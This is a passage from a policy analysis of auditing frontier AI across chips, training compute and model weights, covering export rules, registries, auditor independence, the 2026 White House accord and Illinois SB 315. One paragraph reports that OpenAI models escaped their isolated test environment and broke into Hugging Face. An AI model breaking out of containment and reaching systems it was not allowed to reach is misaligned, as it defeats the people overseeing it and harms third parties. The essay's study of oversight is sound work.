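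This approach depends on predicting what a model can do. Tests can miss an ability that users later discover, and somebody may add one by fine-tuning. Acting early also does little about similar models from other developers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though the gap changes with every major release. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, a gap that short might give governments and companies only a few months to prepare for an open model with the same abilities.

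BIS also intended the 2025 export rule to make the most advanced models spread in stages, so that researchers could understand the risks and develop protections first. Even a delay of a few months could help if it gave software companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, but it would help much less against a risk for which nobody has a defence.

### Controlling the chips that run the copies

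The current American approach bases accountability on chips instead of weights. Copied weights can't run without hardware, and a service with 500 loaded copies, like the one described earlier, needs 20,000 chips. An operator would struggle to hide that many chips from a good registry, whether it had bought, stolen or downloaded the weights.

Limits on computing power are much less reassuring for small numbers of copies. BIS says its new rule addresses computing power for running advanced models as well as training them. National Law Review notes that the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half of what the 2025 rule let each customer buy in a year without a licence. But a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each take up 500 GB, which fits in the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s. A restricted company could rent 94 such servers and remain below the threshold. Each server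 could run its own copy of the model and answer many requests at the same time.

Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how widely somebody can use a copied model than at preventing its use. That may be enough if the danger comes from scale, as when a government uses AI to read an entire population's messages, but it is not enough if one copy could help a small group plan a cyberattack or make a weapon.

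The protection also weakens as models get smaller. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. If developers learn to put today's frontier abilities into a model of that size, chip auditors will have nothing useful to count unless they monitor personal computers, which Shavit rejected.

### Duties that follow a model's descendants

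A model registry would record where each model came from instead of trying to count copies. Each entry would name the developer, the model's hash, the models it was derived from, the training compute, and the organisations that had received the weights. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would register the result as derived from it. If the original developer later found a serious flaw, it could warn the companies responsible for the affected derived models.

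The registry could also add up compute along the family tree:

total compute of a derived model = parent's total + additional training

Without this sum, a developer could avoid a limit by dividing one long training run into several models that each looked small. The 2025 export rule partly applied such a sum, since it counted later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold but left out the computing used to collect and prepare training data. On a natural reading, this would have excluded the teacher's compute from a distilled student's total. Counting all of it would be unfair to a developer who had used only a few of the teacher's answers, so a registry should probably list teachers separately from parents.

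Some of this information is already public. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lets uploaders name the model they built on. Uploaders report this themselves, but anyone can compare the weights when both models are open. An auditor could compare a random sample of uploads with popular base models and ask for an explanation whenever a close match was missing from an upload's listed lineage.

A registry works best for people who are willing to identify themselves. A criminal group would not register a stolen model, and someone can upload a fine-tuned model anonymously. Businesses that are easier to find, such as hosting services and companies that sell access to models, could instead have a duty to refuse unregistered models above a certain size. This would make it harder to build a large business on a stolen model, but it would not affect private use.

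Registration could also burden harmless work. Hobbyists and students make thousands of small changes to open models, and few of them could afford a lawyer. An exemption for small amounts of additional training would spare most of them. But removing a model's safeguards may take very little compute, so some of the most troubling versions would probably go unregistered.

### The case for open weights

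Advocates of open weights see the spread of copies as a benefit because it lets many people study and improve a model without asking permission. BIS accepted much of this argument in 2025 even as it tried to restrict closed models. It pointed to small research groups working on safety and on defences against cyberattacks. It also noted that small companies, with language skills that the leading AI developers lacked, had built many of the leading translation applications from open models.

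Open weights are particularly useful for outside scrutiny. Anyone who examines a closed model depends on the developer for access and may not know whether the model has changed since the last test. With open weights, no company can end an audit because it dislikes the findings. An auditor can record the file's hash, run tests privately and publish results that others can repeat on the same file. The auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

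Another argument for publishing weights is that if only a few companies hold capable models, they can set prices, decide which uses to allow and withdraw a service that a customer depends on. A hospital with its own copy can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a foreign government with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the US government or a supplier will cut off its access. A published model also remains available for research after its developer loses interest in it.

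Secrecy may protect the public less than it seems. If foreign intelligence services can steal closed models anyway, as the reported SL3 ratings suggest, secrecy mainly keeps those models from researchers, small companies and defenders. Restrictions in one country may also lead developers in other countries to publish first, which would give those countries the users and the influence over how people build on the models.

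Advocates add that an open model should be compared with what people could already do using search engines, textbooks and closed models. If it helps a criminal no more than these do, banning it does some harm and almost no good. The argument is strong when a model's abilities are already widely available, which is probably true of most published models.

The case for open weights is weaker for the first model that makes some serious harm much easier. BIS warned that having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. A developer also can't force anyone to install a safer version. BIS approved of open weights only "for now", under conditions that can change. At the time, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than their closed rivals.

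A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it, so if it is unsure about a model with new and potentially dangerous abilities, it has good reason to wait for independent tests. The case for waiting is weak if the model only matches those already in circulation. After publication, an auditor can no longer check the developer's custody of the model, but can still examine what the developer knew beforehand, which tests it ran and why it decided the results were good enough.

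## Who should audit each stage, and what makes an auditor independent?

An unfavorable audit report can cost a company a lot of money. It might hold up a chip order, reveal an undeclared training run or show that a developer guards its weights poorly. The company can influence the findings without offering a bribe, for instance by hiring a lenient firm, promising it more work or withholding documents. Whether this succeeds depends largely on the terms on which the auditor works.

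### Tests of independence

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for one that is easy to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues point to repeated problems with this practice in other industries. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list. If the company still chooses, standard contracts at least stop auditors from competing by asking for less access. Most evaluators of AI models still negotiate each contract privately.

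An auditor may soften its findings to win next year's contract, even when its fee doesn't depend on the result. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Specialists in frontier AI would find this hard to avoid, because a firm that charged its clients equally would need seven of them to get below 15 per cent and eleven to get below 10. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. One way would be for all developers to pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire the auditors.

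An auditor's other business with the company can also compromise its independence, as when a firm assesses safety controls it helped to design (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Another common conflict is that many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. Because a long wait could leave too few experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. A lead auditor might then present a conflicted subcontractor's work as their own, but requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally would discourage this.

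People may doubt an auditor's independence because of its beliefs as well as its finances. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that Trump administration officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Excluding everyone with a strong opinion about AI risk would leave almost no qualified auditors. A better safeguard is to publish the criteria before the audit and record the methods well enough for a second auditor to repeat the work.

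An auditor with no conflicts of interest can still be misled if the company chooses what evidence the auditor sees. In financial auditing, refusing to provide evidence counts against the company unless it has a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want the same rule for AI. Auditors can protect a company's legitimate secrets by working on its premises or by each examining a different part of the operation. The second arrangement is close to separate audits of chips, compute and weights.

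The audit report has to reach someone who can act on it. If only managers receive it, they can suppress it, so the full version should also go to the board and, where the law provides for one, a regulator. The company should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but not change the conclusion. The auditor also needs the right to publish its scope, conclusion and reservations, and a fixed term that the company can't end early without explaining why to someone outside the company.

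### Nvidia as a test case

Nvidia has better evidence about its chips than any outsider, but it also has a large financial interest in what that evidence shows. Nobody outside the company appointed it to check its customers, and the checks are funded by sales to those same customers. An order for 10,000 chips at $30,000 each is worth $300 million. If Nvidia found that a customer had diverted chips, it could lose the next order and would have to admit that its earlier screening had failed. Nvidia also decides what the public learns about its findings, as with its count of Megaspeed's chips.

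Nvidia is harder for customers to dismiss than most auditors because it dominates the market. A small cloud company that objects to Nvidia's chip count has few other places to buy chips, so it can put little pressure on Nvidia. But Nvidia has little protection against pressure from customers that place orders worth billions.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work under commercial pressure. Nvidia should therefore only supply evidence, such as serial numbers, shipping records and attestation results, while an outside body chooses the sample, visits the sites and signs the report. The outside body should also test whether Nvidia's list of chips is complete, for example by comparing it with the foundry's production figures and the server makers' deliveries.

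### Candidates for each stage

No existing organisation combines the necessary skills and access with full independence:

| Stage | Candidate | What it offers | Conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export-control agency, such as BIS | Legal powers and licence records | Few inspectors; it would be judging exports that it had approved |
| Chips | Manufacturer | Serial numbers, attestation, telemetry | Sells to the companies it checks |
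| Chips | Registry body | A record of every reported transfer | Can't credibly audit its own ledger |
| Chips | Accounting or inspection firm | Long experience of counting stock | May sell the company other services; may know little about chip security |
| Training compute | Cloud operator | Billing records and telemetry | Earns money from the developer |
| Training compute | Specialist technical verifier | Can test transcripts and compute accounts | Few possible clients; needs developers' goodwill for access |
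| Training compute | Government AI institute | Technical staff who don't depend on fees | Usually needs the developer's consent; open to political pressure |
| Weights | Security assessor | Attempted thefts, tests of keys and access | May sell the remedies; can't match a foreign intelligence service |
| Weights | Intelligence agency | Knows how state attackers work | May want the weights, or a way to reach them, for itself |

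The best arrangement for chips would probably be a public registry and a separate inspection firm that the registry's keepers did not choose. BIS could then use the results to enforce the law with better information than it has now. As Ansari explains, export controls depend on somebody being able to verify a chip's end use after its sale, but they don't provide the means to do so.

Training compute is the hardest stage to find auditors for. According to Ansari, the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. The British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, but testing how a model behaves takes different skills from working out what a cluster computed. The British institute also tests by agreement with developers, so it may lose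 access if it annoys them.

Dividing audits among several auditors gives little protection against abuse if one person can direct them all. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. If BIS audited chips and CAISI audited training, the auditors would have different staff and skills, but the Secretary of Commerce could still instruct both to ignore violations.

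Auditors for model weights are easier to find. Companies already hire security firms to try to break into their systems, and Brundage and colleagues consider this market better established than the rest of AI assessment. But to audit against the top of RAND's security scale, a private firm would need classified knowledge from a government.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. An auditor at the lower levels relies heavily on the company's statements and can find mistakes, while one at the higher levels also looks for deliberate deception.

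| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | Feasible from (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of the models' internals, samples of training logs, compute records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
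| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, any staff member or process | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments beginning soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

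Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 would establish what a cluster had computed. An AAL-1 auditor takes the developer's description of its training on trust. An AAL-2 auditor sees records of how the developer divided its computing power, but could still miss an undisclosed run. Auditors could rule out secret runs above an agreed size only at AAL-3, using compute accounting supported by cryptographic evidence such as proof of training. Since proof of training still needs research, early 2027 looks optimistic.

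AAL-4 is intended to be strong enough to verify a treaty. Auditors would use hardware attestation and take apart sample hardware to look for tampering. Several teams would independently run the same checks instead of each auditing one stage. This duplication makes a corrupt auditor easier to expose, because another team has examined the same evidence, but dividing the work by stage would give each team access to fewer secrets.

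The framework covers only the hardware a developer uses. An AAL-4 audit of OpenAI could account for OpenAI's clusters but not for chips that a smuggler had sold to somebody else. Brundage and colleagues also designed the framework for closed models, and only part of it applies to open weights.

Practice fell far short of this when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as its ordinary users. They usually tested it once, although developers kept changing it, and companies sometimes did not name the evaluators. The survey counts a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed each other's systems. Rivals have the right skills and little reason to be lenient, but they may go easy on each other when the assessments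 are mutual.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
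- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet on compliance by then.

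These dates give the companies four weeks to hire an auditor, which may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves. An early start could still be useful if the auditor helps expose weak drafts, but an auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own work.

The accord concerns the behaviour of models, and its references to cybersecurity are about what models might do to other systems. A company could therefore keep every commitment without anyone counting its chips, checking its total training compute or testing whether its weights can be stolen. The gap is clearest for Nvidia, which signed as a company responsible for frontier models. The four layers don't require its auditor to find out where its chips have gone.

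Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and strict accreditation rules would probably help it against less established competitors, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined. National Law Review makes the same point and adds that the companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to take their word that they passed.

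### Illinois and California

Illinois has the first American law that requires an independent audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit duty applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and their internal controls.

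The Illinois law does fairly well on qualifications and payment. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer may pay the auditor, but not on condition of a particular result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor and receives the report first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so on this account even the regulators would not automatically see the full text.

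Of the three stages, the law covers weights best. Developers must publish a safety framework. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that this must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by their own staff. But the law firms mention no minimum level of protection, so a developer with weak security might pass an audit by describing it honestly and following that description. Training compute matters mainly for deciding which companies the law covers, and there is no audit of the chip supply. A developer that reported 9 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 1.1 × 10^26 could stay outside the law, and no auditor would discover the mistake.

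A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so the first fine would be no larger than the price of a thorough audit. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The company would probably worry more about how its customers react.

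The Illinois House passed the law 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

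Audit firms exist, and some have the necessary skills. But the law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough. Illinois has until 2028 to help develop such criteria. Without them, each auditor will largely decide for itself what substantial compliance means.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 address AI auditors, though neither divides auditing by stage. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits if their models caused harm. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to exclude a bad auditor, while certification would give developers a reason to seek an audit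 without being ordered to. Under SB 813, certifying bodies might compete for developers by being lenient, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw its approval.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators at the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a training run as it happens, whereas an annual auditor might arrive months after it ends. They could also notice problems that never reach a written report.

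But embedded evaluators who share an office with the developers for years may come to trust them too much, and they may depend on the company for their passes, computers and daily cooperation. The pledges would be more convincing if another organisation employed the evaluators, rotated them regularly and could publish their concerns. Embedded evaluators could cover training well, and custody of weights too if they had access to the storage systems, but they would see only the chips their host company uses.

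The current rules and promises leave most of the three stages without a dedicated auditor:

| Rule or promise | Chips | Training compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not covered | Covers models' behaviour during training, not the amount of compute | No explicit check of custody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not covered | Used as a threshold | Covers the developer's protection of unreleased weights |
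| California SB 813 | No separate audit | No separate audit | No separate audit |
| California AB 1405 | Regulates auditors, not a stage | Regulates auditors, not a stage | Regulates auditors, not a stage |
| Embedded evaluators | At most the host's own chips | Could observe runs directly | Depends on access to storage |

### Voluntary or compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary audits is speed. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, and no one had to pass a law first. Companies also know far more about their systems than legislators do. National Law Review suggests that independent audits could be a middle way between self-regulation and detailed government rules, because a requirement for effective controls and outside testing would go out of date more slowly than a law that prescribed how to build a model.

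Customers can make voluntary audits work. Manufacturers pay independent laboratories to test consumer products because shoppers avoid products without a trusted mark. Business customers and insurers could demand audits of AI models in the same way, and a developer with a good report would have an advantage over rivals. A few years of voluntary audits would also train auditors and show which methods work before a law makes audits compulsory.

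This pressure is weaker for the risks that chip and weight audits address. A hospital that buys an AI service wants to know whether the model gives safe answers. It has much less reason to pay extra for a developer that can account for its chips or resist foreign spies, since most of the harm from a smuggled chip or stolen model would fall on other people. Brundage and colleagues add that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the rest. Voluntary audits are therefore most promising for developers that want to prove their models are safe. They are a poor way to find smuggled chips, because companies that have such chips won't volunteer.

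## What can be missed between separate audits?

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and the chip, training and weights auditors all issue clean reports. The chip auditor samples the racks and finds every serial number it asks for. The training auditor compares the declared run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the operator's chip-hours, and the declared total is below a legal limit of 10^26. The weights auditor finds every registered copy of the finished model in place and the keys under proper control.

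On day 70, however, the developer had sent a checkpoint to a partner that adapts models for banks. The two companies had a contract, and nobody meant to hide anything. The partner keeps the file on an ordinary server, where a dozen of its engineers can read it, and is training the model further on 500 chips of its own.

Each auditor had part of the evidence and did their work correctly, but none of them visited the partner. The training auditor had the checkpoint's hash but was testing how the developer had made the file, not where it went. The weights auditor checked the finished model because that was what the developer had registered. The chip auditor knew about the partner's 500 chips, which were where the registry listed them.

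### Hand-off records

The companies could close this gap by keeping a record each time chips, computing time or weights pass from one party to another. The sender and the receiver would both sign it, so an auditor could compare two accounts of the same event.

| Hand-off | What the record contains | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reach an operator | Serial numbers, site, date | The chip registry |
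| An operator assigns chips to a developer | Account, number of chips, start and end times | The developer's declared runs |
| A training run passes checkpoints to storage | Hash and date of every checkpoint, including any deleted later | The list of registered copies |
| Weights leave the developer | Hash, recipient, purpose, storage site, deletion date | The recipient's own list of copies |

The weights audit would then cover anyone who signs for a copy. The partner would have to sign another record before passing the file to anyone else.

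For each of the run's checkpoints, the auditor should ask both where the file is now and who has received a copy, because the day-70 checkpoint may still be in the developer's store even if someone else has a copy.

If the companies keep no record, the auditors have to look for traces. The storage system may have logged 2 TB of reads that don't match any server start, and the partner's 500 chips must be running some workload. The records contain names, dates and hashes but no code or weights, so a leak would do limited harm, though it would reveal business relationships that some companies would rather keep private.

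### When does separation help?

Suppose each audit catches 90 per cent of the violations visible to it. If a violation is visible to only one audit, the chance of catching it is 90 per cent. If it is visible to all three and their errors are independent, they all miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the chance of catching it is 99.9 per cent. The day-70 checkpoint was visible to none of the audits, so the chance of catching it was zero.

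Violations that no auditor can see may matter more than the quality of each audit. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, of which 600 are visible to one auditor, 250 to two, 50 to all three and 100 to none. If each auditor independently catches 90 per cent of the violations it can see, about 163 will be missed. Raising that rate to 99 per cent would still leave about 106 missed. Keeping the rate at 90 per cent but adding hand-off records that make the last 100 visible to one auditor would leave only about 73 missed.

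Audits of chips, compute and custody would miss some failures even with perfect records, because they do not test how a model behaves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. This could have happened with every chip in its rack, every operation declared and every weight file in its store. The outside investigation also had a gap, because OpenAI limited METR's report to one week of a two-month episode, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* explains.

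#### Shared records and a shared paymaster

The figure of 99.9 per cent depends on independent errors. If all three auditors rely on the same operator's list of clusters and the list leaves one out, they will all miss whatever happens there. Let c be the chance that a shared record misleads all of them, and q each auditor's chance of missing the violation when the record is sound. Then:

chance of detection = 1 − [c + (1 − c) × q³]

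If each auditor still catches 90 per cent on its own, the results are:

| Chance that a shared record misleads all three | Chance that at least one catches the violation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the second and third audits add nothing. Auditors should therefore get some of their evidence from different places, such as the foundry's deliveries, the electricity company's meter and the partner's own files.

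Having one company pay all three auditors can undo the benefit of separate audits. Suppose each auditor detects 90 per cent of the violations it can see, and whoever pays it can persuade it to drop a finding one time in ten. Each auditor then reports 81 per cent of those violations. If three unrelated bodies pay the auditors, the chance that at least one reports a violation visible to all three is 99.3 per cent. If one company pays them all, and each time persuades either all three or none, the chance drops to 89.9 per cent. For a violation that only one audit can see, the chance is 81 per cent either way, so separate funding helps only where the audits overlap.

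Overlap between audits also produces more false accusations. If each auditor wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest companies, three independent auditors will together accuse about 14 per cent of them. Somebody has to investigate those accusations, and companies will complain about them with some justification.

### How accountants join partial audits

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because companies outsource payroll, data storage and much else. The supplier, called a service organisation, hires an auditor to report on its controls, and its customers' auditors can use that report instead of each visiting the supplier. *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) is the international standard for this work, and American auditors issue similar reports called SOC reports.

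When a supplier relies on a second supplier, a SOC report can treat the second supplier's services in two ways. With the carve-out method, the auditor excludes those services from the examination. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the report must still describe the services and the types of controls that the second supplier should have. With the inclusive method, the auditor tests the second supplier's controls too. Linford & Co, an audit firm, notes that the second supplier must then provide a written assertion about its controls and a letter of representation, so the method works only if that supplier cooperates.

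Under the carve-out method, the weights report in the example would have named the partner, described what it does with the checkpoint, listed the protections it was supposed to have, and stated that nobody had tested them. That would have been much better than leaving the partner out, because a reader could have asked for the partner's own audit report and checked that it covered the right months. Under the inclusive method, the weights auditor would have found the ordinary server. The inclusive method seems worth the trouble for a frontier model's weights, since a thief needs only one badly protected copy. A carve-out may be acceptable for a supplier that handles only encrypted files and never has the key.

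Group audits solve a different part of the problem by assigning responsibility for the whole. When a corporation has subsidiaries in many countries, component auditors examine particular subsidiaries or activities, and a group auditor gives an opinion on the combined accounts. IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)* (2022), the international standard for such audits, makes one person, the group engagement partner, ultimately responsible for the result. The published opinion must not mention the component auditors unless the law requires it, and any mention must say that it does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility.

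Several of the standard's rules would transfer well to AI:

- The group auditor checks that the combined accounts include every business unit. A lead AI auditor would check that the audits had covered every cluster and every recipient of weights.
- The group auditor confirms that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones that went into the group accounts. The AI equivalent is to confirm that the model whose training one auditor tested has the same hash as the model another found in the store.
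- Component auditors report whether they did the work requested, whether they met the independence rules, and any fraud or weak controls they found.
- If management restricts access so severely that no opinion is possible, the auditor must withdraw or, where the law forbids that, state that it cannot give one.

The standard also covers "aggregation risk", the risk that small errors become serious when added together, so the group auditor must set a lower tolerance for each component than for the whole. Audits of training compute need the same rule. If a developer uses five clusters and the auditor of each ignores gaps below 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the ignored compute could total nearly 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

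The comparison is weaker on access, because an AI developer can't order its chip supplier or cloud operator to show auditors their records, as a parent company can with the subsidiaries it controls. Those firms also serve the developer's rivals. A lead auditor would have to get access through a law or through contracts signed before the work began.

### Who is responsible in law?

Companies can lose track of one another even when no audit is at fault. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in its supply chain beyond which a company can't see. A company normally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with, but little about the rest. The developer in the example knows its partner and may know which banks the partner serves, but it probably doesn't know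 who hosts the banks' software.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the problem of "many hands". Components that pass separate tests also may not be safe together, partly because the testers may have assumed different threats. For example, a chip auditor might plan for a careless operator and a weights auditor for a foreign spy. Neither would then have tested for an operator who works with the spy.

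Cobbe and colleagues want accountability to follow actual control over each activity, but they do not say in detail how to allocate it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the developer in the example would bear most of the responsibility for the checkpoint, because it decided to send the file and could have set conditions. The partner would be responsible for its poorly protected server, and the operator that rented out the 20,000 chips would bear very little responsibility.

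Courts could avoid some of this sorting. Jotwell's review of work by Cobbe and colleagues mentions arguments for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and for enterprise liability, which treats connected businesses as one. Either would give companies a reason to ask what their partners do with a model. But courts award damages only after harm occurs, and a company can't manage a risk from a firm it has never heard of. Regulators also have trouble identifying these firms, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply one another.

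#### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

When Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023, the draft AI Act could have made a company that repurposed an AI service responsible for how someone else had trained it, while the original developer had no duties. The law now partly corrects this. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, such as a system that screens job applicants, takes over the legal duties of its provider. But the first provider must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. The first provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

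Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the law. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

If the partner in the example sold banks a high-risk system for judging loan applicants, it would need such an agreement with the developer. An auditor could use the agreement as a hand-off record, since it would name both companies and the model. But Article 25 doesn't require the agreement to state where the partner stores the weights or who can read them. If the partner built only a harmless office assistant, Article 25 wouldn't require an agreement.

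Longer supply chains are harder to handle. The text refers only to agreements between the provider and each supplier. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a provider can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and that a supplier may not know its product is part of a high-risk system. He recommends passing information along existing contracts instead, with each company asking its own suppliers for what the next company down the chain needs. This is more practical, but a single company that fails to ask can stop the information from getting through, and Schnurr acknowledges that the law largely doesn't address the duties of companies further up the chain.

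He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would protect small suppliers from too many requests but exclude most chipmakers and many cloud operators. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which could benefit from a narrow duty, gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, although the paper states that the views are the author's own.

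Schnurr's most useful idea for separate audits is that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information and pass on only its conclusion. He says Article 25 provides no independent legal basis for this, but companies could arrange it by contract. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms and could include such an auditor in them without a new law.

### When one company owns every stage

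Google designs its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models and sells access to them through its own cloud. Cobbe and colleagues count it among the few vertically integrated AI providers, which own the data centres, servers, networks and customer interfaces. This helps an auditor because one company holds the records of every stage and can't blame a supplier if a file is missing.

Many of the records that auditors compare come from companies with opposing interests. A buyer that pays for 10,000 chips will complain if it receives 9,000, and a developer will dispute a bill for hours it did not use. Transfers inside one company produce no such disputes. Suppose an integrated company has 100,000 chips as fast as H100s and bills outside customers for 40 per cent of the chips' time over 90 days. The other 60 per cent is about 130 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform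 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, with no customer invoices to check it against.

Dividing the audits by stage would also help less at such a company, because the same managers could choose the evidence for all three auditors and pay their fees. If the auditors all rely on a shared record that misleads all of them one time in ten, three audits are no more reliable than one.

The company could require its chip, cloud and model divisions to sign hand-off records, as separate companies would. That would catch honest mistakes but might not catch deception, because everyone who signs works for the same chief executive. To detect deception, an auditor would need outside evidence, such as the foundry's delivery records for the chips and the electricity supplier's readings. Weights are the hardest to check this way, because moving a checkpoint from a Google research team to a Google product team may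 leave no record at any other company, so the auditor would need direct access to the storage logs.

A developer may be only partly integrated. If it rents all its chips, an auditor can check the cloud provider's bills, but the developer may still handle a large share of the hand-offs involving weights itself. Auditors should therefore decide how much outside evidence they need for each hand-off rather than for the company as a whole.

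### Should one lead auditor be responsible?

The day-70 checkpoint is a good argument for a single lead auditor. Three specialists each had a clue, and a person with all three might have noticed that a checkpoint had gone to a company with 500 chips and no weights audit. A lead auditor would also be responsible for the boundaries between the audits, so if every scope left out the partner, the regulator would know whom to ask. Brundage and colleagues favour a lead auditor for similar reasons.

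The objection to a lead auditor is that one organisation would again know the secrets of all three stages, bringing back the dangers that separation was meant to reduce. The lead's mistakes could also affect all three audits. If the lead wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the findings it receives, the 99.9 per cent chance of detection falls to 94.9 per cent, however good the specialists are.

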